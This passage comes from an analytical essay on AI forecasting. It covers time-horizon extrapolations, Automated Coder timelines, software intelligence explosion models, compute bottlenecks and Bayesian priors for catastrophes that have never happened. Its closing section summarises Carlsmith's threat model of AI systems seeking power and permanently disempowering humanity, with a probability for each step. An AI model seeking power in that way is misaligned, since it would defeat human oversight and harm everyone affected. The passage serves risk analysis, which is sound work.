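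A working month is about 167 hours and a hundred working years are about 200,000. Starting from 16 hours, the limit of METR's older suite, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a working month and 13.6 to reach a hundred working years. At four months a doubling, that is 14 and 54 months. Starting from a 40-hour week, it takes only 2.1 and 12.3 doublings. The table gives all waits in months, and its last column uses the 196-day doubling time that METR calculated in January for the whole period since 2019.

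| Required horizon | From 16 hours, doubling every 4 months | From 40 hours, every 3.6 months | From 40 hours, every 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 14 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 working year | 28 | 20 | 36 |
| 3 working years | 34 | 26 | 47 |
| 100 working years | 54 | 44 | 79 |

As with training computation, exponential growth turns large differences in the threshold into modest differences in the date. Suppose the required horizon lies between the first and last rows. Its median is 100,000 hours under a prior uniform in hours, 5,800 under a log-uniform prior, and 330 under a prior uniform in 1/hours. The largest and smallest medians differ by a factor of 300, but if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the median waits are 41, 26 and 11 months. If the threshold is an 80% horizon while the starting point is a 50% one, every wait lengthens by the same amount, seven months if b is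 1.

The tasks in METR's suite are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap of that size would mean a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing.

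### Faster and faster doublings

The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Under superexponential growth, each takes less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

T·(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

months. When r is below 1, this approaches T/(1 − r) however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. With a first doubling of 3.6 months and r = 0.9, that date is 36 months away. The next table starts from 40 hours and again gives the wait in months.

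| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 working year | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| 3 working years | 19 | 26 | 36 |
| 100 working years | 26 | 44 | 80 |
| no limit | 36 | never | never |

The growth law hardly affects the result if AI could take over coding at a task length of one month, but it is the most important part of the calculation if the required length is a hundred years.

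The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of a very rapid transition to superintelligence, relied on superexponential growth. The target then was a "superhuman coder", a more demanding version of the Automated Coder. One of the models extended METR's trend. With its other inputs at their medians, it gave a date of January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth.

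In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of these models. One of the main objections was that the starting point hardly matters if the curve becomes infinite on a fixed date. By the formula above, if each doubling were 10% faster than the last, an AI that could manage only 40-second tasks would reach a horizon of one working year in 30 months, only 14 months later than an AI that starts at 40 hours. If every doubling took the same time, the difference would be 43 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed r and only weakly on how capable AI is today.

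The AI Futures Project later acknowledged that the old model did not properly allow for diminishing returns to software research, and that a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up that research along the way. The project still argued that growth would be superexponential, because an AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of every length, and on the natural reading of "horizon" this means an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the curve must bend upwards at some point. The bend could come at a hundred hours or at a million, and it could be a sudden jump.

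The historical data do not favour an early bend. METR compared several curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite in finite time. Growth has been faster since 2024, but this may be because companies began spending heavily on reinforcement learning that year. They cannot keep raising its share of computation indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicted for these reasons that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

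Treating each doubling of task length as an equal step is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An AI that improved steadily would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then appear to slow down. Whether growth looks exponential or superexponential depends partly on which tasks make up the scale.

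### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced its old model in December 2025. The new model projects the horizon from effective compute, and allows for slower growth in computing power and staff and for AI speeding up its own development. For one set of inputs, the date for a superhuman coder, calculated with median parameters, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. Another year came from modelling the computation that experiments need, a year from lower projections of computing power and staff, and a year from revised parameters. The group says that changes to the modelling affected its views more than new evidence did.

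Kokotajlo's forecast date for an Automated Coder was very sensitive to the assumed growth law. Switching from superexponential to exponential growth, with everything else fixed, delayed the date by five years, to 2034. Using exponential growth with the shorter doubling time of recent years, about four months, moved it to 2030.

Thomas Kwa found an even wider range in February 2026. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa reports that one of the model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter plays the role of r, but it acts on effective compute rather than on months. Harder doublings are therefore delayed both because they need more effective compute and because they fall in years when effective compute is growing more slowly. Kwa thinks the time horizon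 is too poorly defined to pin this parameter down.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa's alternative drops the time horizon altogether. It follows the fraction f of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, using two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C·S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of increase. L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power, so C·S is effective compute. E is the amount of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. L is divided by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power. The larger β is, the more quickly further improvements become harder to find. The parameter v measures how readily better AI leads to more automation.

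Kwa draws each parameter independently from a range of what he calls "basically educated guesses". For 1/v the range is 1.5 to 4.2. Raising f from 50% to 99% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v), which is between 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude across this range alone. In the model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year in early 2026 and computing power grows 2.6-fold, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year together. If that pace held, the step from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

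In the full model, where automation also speeds up research, the median date for 99% automation is 2032 (Kwa gives both "mid" and "late" 2032). His sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time and draws the others from their ranges. High values of β and of 1/v delay the date most, and the rest have modest effects. The date stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6, and even a β of 0.9 gives only 2034. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

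That is overconfident if Kwa's ranges are too narrow or if his way of combining them understates the spread. He uses triangular distributions, which put little probability near the ends of a range and none beyond them. If each peaks in the middle, the chance that 1/v exceeds 3.6 is about 10%, the chance that β exceeds 0.9 is 4%, and the chance of both is 0.4%. Uniform distributions over the same ranges would raise the chance of both to 3%, and it could be 14% if high values of the two always went together. The data don't rule out either alternative. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and says he does not put much weight on the exact dates. He also doubts that anyone could test the model against the past, because AI automated so little of its own development before 2025.

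Some of his other assumptions have the opposite effect. In the model, AI never automates every task, and horizons never grow superexponentially. The median under those restrictions is 2032, which is some evidence that forecasts of the early 2030s do not depend on an infinite horizon. They still depend on how effective compute translates into automated work, which is the same kind of unknown as the required horizon.

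### Lower thresholds and new anchors

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

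Kokotajlo's lower threshold probably changed the forecast less than the faster pace did. If twelve doublings had remained, the faster pace would have shortened the forecast by 18 months under exponential growth, and the lower threshold by another six. But the lower threshold is harder to justify, because the forecast already reflected Opus 4.6's performance through the model's measured horizon. Using that performance again to lower the threshold is reasonable only to the extent that the model was more useful than its horizon suggested.

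By August the group wanted to depend less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they add two other ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on a general index of AI capabilities. The group extrapolates this relationship to the level of revenue that its members guess would correspond to an Automated Coder.

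The other anchor, which the group prefers, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The table changes one input at a time.

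| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| uplift of 32 required, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| current uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| current uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 | April 2030 |

The estimate now depends little on the threshold and heavily on the present uplift. Subtracting 1 turns uplifts of 1.04 and 4 into 0.04 and 3, which differ by a factor of 75. This is still an improvement, because researchers can measure the present uplift in experiments but can't measure a threshold that no AI has crossed. METR thought its own result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Surveys of enthusiastic employees probably overestimate the uplift.

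One reader of the update questioned the threshold itself, arguing that a speed-up of human coders, however large, does not show that AI can work without them. If people still do everything that AI cannot, a 20-fold speed-up corresponds to AI doing 95% of the work, and the remaining 5% could be essential to the company.

### Agreement among three anchors

The horizon, uplift and revenue anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He points out that he had guessed the inputs without working out the answers in his head.

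That agreement is weaker evidence if the three estimates' errors are correlated. If the estimates are equally uncertain and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error to √((1 + 2ρ)/3) times that of a single estimate. That is 58% if the errors are independent and 93% if ρ is 0.8, so with a correlation that high the second and third estimates add little.

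The correlation is probably high. Each anchor sets only the effective compute required, which the same model then converts into a date using the same projections of computing power and staff. The same few people, who already had a date in mind, also chose the inputs, including a threshold for each anchor that nobody has observed. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. The agreement shows that one set of beliefs about AI progress is consistent across three measures. It would be more informative if a different group had chosen the inputs for each anchor.

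### The November 2026 revision

Within three months, new evidence went against the shared model. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would have been unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group.

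All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development. A company reaches this milestone when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI, which comes later than the Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Simple extrapolations of various trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

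The group also kept the August model and discarded every simulated history that did not match the new speed-up. The median of the rest was February 2027. This method applies Bayes' rule directly, but with Kokotajlo's inputs it leaves fewer than one simulation in 25. The result therefore depends on the tails of the original parameter distributions, where the forecasters had the least evidence. Such a mismatch can also mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered several such explanations and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later again, because the model then implied slower growth.

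This last update depends entirely on one estimate, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. If progress were only 1.3 times its historical rate, which METR would not have found surprising, the speed-up due to AI would be well below 1.7 and the August forecast would need much less revision.

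## How far AI could speed up its own software progress

If AI takes over a company's research as well as its coding, each improvement to the AI makes it better at producing the next one. Progress could then accelerate even if the company bought no more chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Nobody has observed such a process, so these estimates come from a simulation with four uncertain inputs.

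### The feedback loop and its inputs

The simulation starts when AI can fully automate AI research. Davidson and Houlden take this to mean that a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on. "Software" covers everything else that makes AI better, and it doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

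The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is below 1 because extra researchers working in parallel add less and less. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and progress accelerates. Software cannot improve forever, so the model lowers r by a fixed amount at every doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit.

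| Input | Range | Centre | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial speed-up from automating research | 2 to 32 | 8 | guesses by researchers, other forecasts |
| returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | data on computer vision, then adjustments |
| distance to the limit, in years of recent progress | 6 to 16 | 10 | rough estimates and interviews |
| returns to parallel labour, p | | 0.3 | no good evidence |

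The priors are log-uniform, and only the prior for r starts from measurements of research. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden adjusted this to 1.2 and set the range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side.

They estimate the distance to the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning a profession. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, it is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and they allow for a gap of two to six. They add four to ten more for how far learning could improve beyond the human brain. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as a year of progress.

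The next table shows how much the results depend on r, with the other inputs held at their central values. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months and supplies half of AI progress, so three years of AI progress equals 24 doublings of software.

| r at the start | Months to make three years of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | thousands |
| 0.8 | 28 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 7.5 |
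| 2 | 3.7 |
| 3.6 | 2.7 |

With these inputs, three years of progress fit into one if r is at least about 1, so the headline figure of 60% is close to the probability that r exceeds 1. The time is also inversely proportional to the initial speed-up. If r is 1.2, an initial speed-up of 2 gives 30 months, and one of 32 gives less than two months.

### Rival priors for r

| Prior for r | Median | Chance that r > 1 |
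|---|---|---|
| log-uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 58% |
| lognormal, with 90% between 0.4 and 3.6 | 1.2 | 61% |
| uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| uniform in 1/r, over the same range | 0.72 | 33% |

The first two priors nearly agree, although the lognormal has tails and the log-uniform has hard edges. The uniform prior differs because its median is 2 rather than 1.2. Lowering its upper end to 2 brings the median back to 1.2 and gives 62.5%. The prior in the last row is uniform over the number of times research must double for software to double once, which is an equally natural way to describe the unknown. Replacing the log-uniform prior with the uniform one would raise the headline 60% by roughly twenty percentage points.

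This range covers less than one order of magnitude, compared with twenty or more for the origin of life. The choice of prior still matters because the threshold of 1 is so near the middle of the range, which also makes the prior's centre matter at least as much as its shape. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models. A log-uniform prior extending a factor of three either side of the central estimate gives a 42% probability of exceeding 1 using the chess estimate and 79% using the language model estimate.

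### Where the ranges stop

Davidson and Houlden distrust their exact numbers but are more confident that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be three times faster and might be ten times faster, but will not be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. Their simulation rules out the 30-fold result by assumption. It allows a limit at most 16 years of progress away, so the probability of 30 years of progress in one year is zero whatever the other inputs are.

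The prior's upper end also limits the probability of making ten years of progress in one year. Under a log-uniform prior from 6 to 16 years of progress, there is only a 48% chance that the limit is more than ten years of progress away. This speed-up also requires r to start above 1, and the chance that both conditions hold is 28%. The final probability is lower, because some runs that meet both conditions start too slowly or lose speed too early.

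The upper end of 16 orders of magnitude is a judgement. A commenter on the post added up the possible improvements on human learning and got as much as 14 orders of magnitude, rather than the 12 given in the post. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the simulation's upper end at 10. He had cut the total because it seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice. He then reran the model with 16 in place of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. Using 16 extends the full range to 22 years of progress, which raises from 7% to 29% the share of simulations in which the limit is more than fifteen years away.

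Another critic asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should give a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain the number. Davidson agreed that a much wider range would be fair. He still thought the estimate was somewhat informative, because ten orders of magnitude would exceed the total efficiency gains so far in many areas of technology and be comparable to those in computing hardware, and because r could easily fall below 1 before gains got that large.

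Replacing the hard cutoff with a tail would not by itself answer the criticism. A lognormal prior with 90% of its probability between 6 and 16 years gives about a one in ten thousand chance that the limit is more than 30 years away. If that range holds only half of the probability, the chance rises to 6%. Confidence that progress won't be 30 times faster therefore depends on how sure one is of the 6-to-16-year range, and the interviews behind it are weak grounds for being 90% sure.

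### The compute bottleneck

The most serious objection to the model is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed. As ideas get harder to find, each improvement takes more experiments, so progress eventually slows down no matter how many AIs are designing the experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, puts this objection in terms of a standard formula from economics:

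pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how well one can replace the other, and economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, adding labour can never raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. The table also gives the pace with 900 times today's labour, the amount the simulation starts with.

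| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 900 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | no maximum |

Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up, 2 to 32, happens to match the third column, so it already allows for a severe bottleneck at the start. But their equations fix ρ at zero, which leaves the maximum in the last column out of every simulation. No prior over the four inputs can represent the possibility that ρ is −0.4. A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously has to build a second model and decide how much weight to give each one.

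Forethought reports that estimates of the substitution parameter in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure substitution in AI research itself, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and got two contradictory answers. They examined how computing power per employee changed at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured substitution between labour and computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, meaning labour can readily replace computing power. When they replaced computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

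Both estimates use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, so the contradiction comes entirely from the choice of model. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research computing was a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a change in the true ratio over the years could badly distort the second estimate.

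Davidson replies that the estimates from other industries draw on cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research would multiply labour by thousands. Those estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And with better algorithms, experiments need less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter. Davidson points out that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it cannot distinguish between values of ρ such as −0.4 and −0.1.

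Davidson relies on judgement to estimate ρ. He thinks it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress by less than a factor of ten, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Bottlenecks would then matter mainly in the later stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude (about five years of recent progress) in one year without more hardware.

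Computing power can be a bottleneck even if ρ is zero. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, give computing power about two thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the returns to AI labour by a factor of about three and puts them below 1. Dividing Davidson and Houlden's range for r by three would leave only an 8% chance that r exceeds 1. This probably overcorrects, because their r is already meant to account for labour's limited share. Ho and Whitfill propose settling such questions with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

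### Other structures and newer data

Tadepalli changes a different part of the model, the usual assumption that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli's version separates efficiency, the work an AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Each has its own returns parameter, and an explosion requires both parameters to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

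Using recent data, including METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. In simulations that vary the inputs, efficiency passes the test in 56% of runs, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% "is not the probability" of an explosion, because the input ranges span only the published evidence. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the bottleneck objection applies to it too.

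Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities makes research at least 15% more productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. That works out at 9% a point, short of the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high.

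The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about as fast as research inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to 7%. At that threshold, the loop would already sustain itself if the engineers were right about their own productivity.

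## The chance of a catastrophe that has never happened

If a catastrophe has never happened in n trials, that record can rule out high probabilities, but it fits all probabilities far below 1/n about equally well. An estimate that low therefore has to come from the prior, or from an argument about how the catastrophe would come about.

### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a safety system has handled 1,000 demands without failing, and each demand has the same unknown chance p of causing a failure. The likelihood of that record is (1 − p)^1000. Under a beta prior with v virtual failures and w virtual successes, the chance of failure on the next demand is v/(v + w + 1000). The uniform prior has v = w = 1, which gives 1/1002, or about 0.1%. Jeffreys's prior has v = w = 1/2, which gives 0.5/1001, or about 0.05%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the uniform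 prior for a sensor's chance of missing an intruder, and calls this a common approach in safety work.

A log-uniform prior needs a lowest value, or floor, ε. After n demands without a failure, the posterior mean is

∫(1 − p)^n dp / ∫[(1 − p)^n / p] dp,

with both integrals running from ε to 1. If ε is far below 1/n, the top integral is very nearly 1/(n + 1). The bottom one is very nearly ln(1/ε) − H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 7.49 for n = 1,000. With a floor of 10⁻⁹, ln(1/ε) is 20.72 and the chance of failure is 1/(1001 × 13.24), or 0.0075%. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁸, ln(1/ε) is 41.45 and the chance is 0.003%.

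| Prior | Median of p | Failure on the next demand | Failure within the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 1 in 1,400 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 4,400 | 0.05% | 29% |
| log-uniform, floor 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.0075% | 5% |
| log-uniform, floor 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 42 billion | 0.003% | 2% |

Both floors are far below any value of p that 1,000 demands could detect, yet the choice between them changes the posterior mean by a factor of 2.6. Values of p above 1 in 10,000 supply 90% of the mean under either floor. Lowering the floor spreads the prior over nine more orders of magnitude, which reduces the combined posterior probability of those values from 14% to 5%. The median is much more sensitive, and falls by a factor of about 30,000.

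Haldane's prior, the extreme case, has v = w = 0, so the formula gives a chance of failure of exactly zero, even after only one successful demand. As with the 1/λ prior for AGI, the posterior is not a true probability distribution until at least one failure has occurred. If the system failed on demand 1,001, Haldane's prior and both log-uniform priors would give a chance of about 0.1% that the next demand fails.

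### Humanity's record of survival

The same problem arises with human extinction, because nobody would be here to estimate its rate if it had already happened. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) ask only how high the natural rate could be, which lets them avoid choosing a prior. They assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year, so the likelihood of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). They then compare each rate with a baseline of 10⁻⁸ per year, at which humans would have been nearly certain to survive for 200,000 years. Surviving that long is a tenth as likely at a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year as at the baseline, and a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000.

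| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound at a tenth | Bound at a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| first members of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper bounds, and an estimate still requires a prior. For the 200,000-year record, a prior uniform in the rate gives a posterior mean of 1 in 200,000 a year. A log-uniform prior gives 1 in 1.1 million if its floor is 10⁻⁸ a year and 1 in 3 million if its floor is 10⁻¹². The rate is unlikely to exceed the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year under any of these priors. The posterior probability that it does is 10% under the uniform prior and below 1% under the other two.

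The bound could be too low if science takes a long time to develop, because any scientists would then find a long history of survival behind them, however dangerous that history was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by adding a step that early humans had to complete before they could study their own past. In their simplest model, the step happens at random at a constant rate. Even if that rate is extremely low, the likelihood changes only from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt), and the bound loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because in a very dangerous world the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early, before something killed them, and would find a short record.

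The bound fails if the step takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, because every observer would then have a long record whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, and for the bound to fail, an early start to science would have to be even less likely than that. They point to signs of modern behaviour in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bound also agrees with evidence that depends much less on our own survival. Typical estimates for mammals are below two extinctions per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

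The bound does not cover new technologies, because it applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and the same calculation with 81 years of survival gives an upper bound of 1 in 35 a year, which is too high to be reassuring. The calculation gives no bound for a technology that does not exist yet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the new risks are probably larger than the natural ones. They cite John F. Kennedy's view that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural rate. They acknowledge that both Kennedy's estimate and the one-in-a-thousand figure are guesses.

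### The worst prior consistent with a few beliefs

Engineers who certify safety-critical software need more than an upper bound on past risk, since they must decide whether the next version may run a reactor's protection system. They also distrust any complete prior, because nobody can justify its exact shape. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. An assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then looks for the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for the chance that software will handle its next m demands.

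An assessor of the safety system with 1,000 successful demands might be willing to say only that there is a 90% probability that p is at most 1 in 10,000. Of the priors that fit this statement, the one that gives the highest chance of failure on the next demand puts 90% of its probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% at about 1 in 880. The second value is high enough to matter but low enough that the system could have passed the test, whereas software with a failure probability of one half would almost certainly have failed it. The resulting chance of failure is 0.014%. The calculation needs no floor for p, because this prior puts no probability below 1 in 10,000.

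| Stated beliefs | Worst case after 1,000 demands | Worst case after 1,000,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 90% that p is at most 10⁻⁴ | 0.014% | 0.010% |
| the same, and 50% that p is at most 10⁻⁹ | 0.008% | 0.00002% |

With only the first belief, a million successful demands hardly help. The assessor has not ruled out that p is exactly 1 in 10,000, so the worst case can never fall below that. If the assessor also holds the second belief, that the software is quite likely to be almost perfect, successful demands can lower the worst case further. But 1,000 demands cannot test a belief about such low failure probabilities, so the assessor has to justify it in some other way, such as by a detailed analysis of the code.

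The worst prior also depends on the claim. Suppose the assessor instead wants to know how confident to be, after the 1,000 demands, that p is at most 1 in 10,000. The prior that was worst for the next demand gives 96% confidence. The true worst case is still 90%, because the doubtful 10% could lie just above 1 in 10,000, where the test cannot distinguish it from the rest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against using the worst prior for one claim to judge another when testing autonomous vehicles, because the resulting error is always optimistic. The method also assumes that the statistical model is correct. Salako and Muhammad note earlier findings that even small departures from independence between demands can change the conservative results significantly.

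### Carlsmith's six steps

An AI system that could permanently take power from humanity has no operating record, so estimates of that risk start from an argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| people can build, at reasonable cost, AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
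| they have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| it is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| the loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% |

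Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. He called this figure highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities can shift the product that much. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%.

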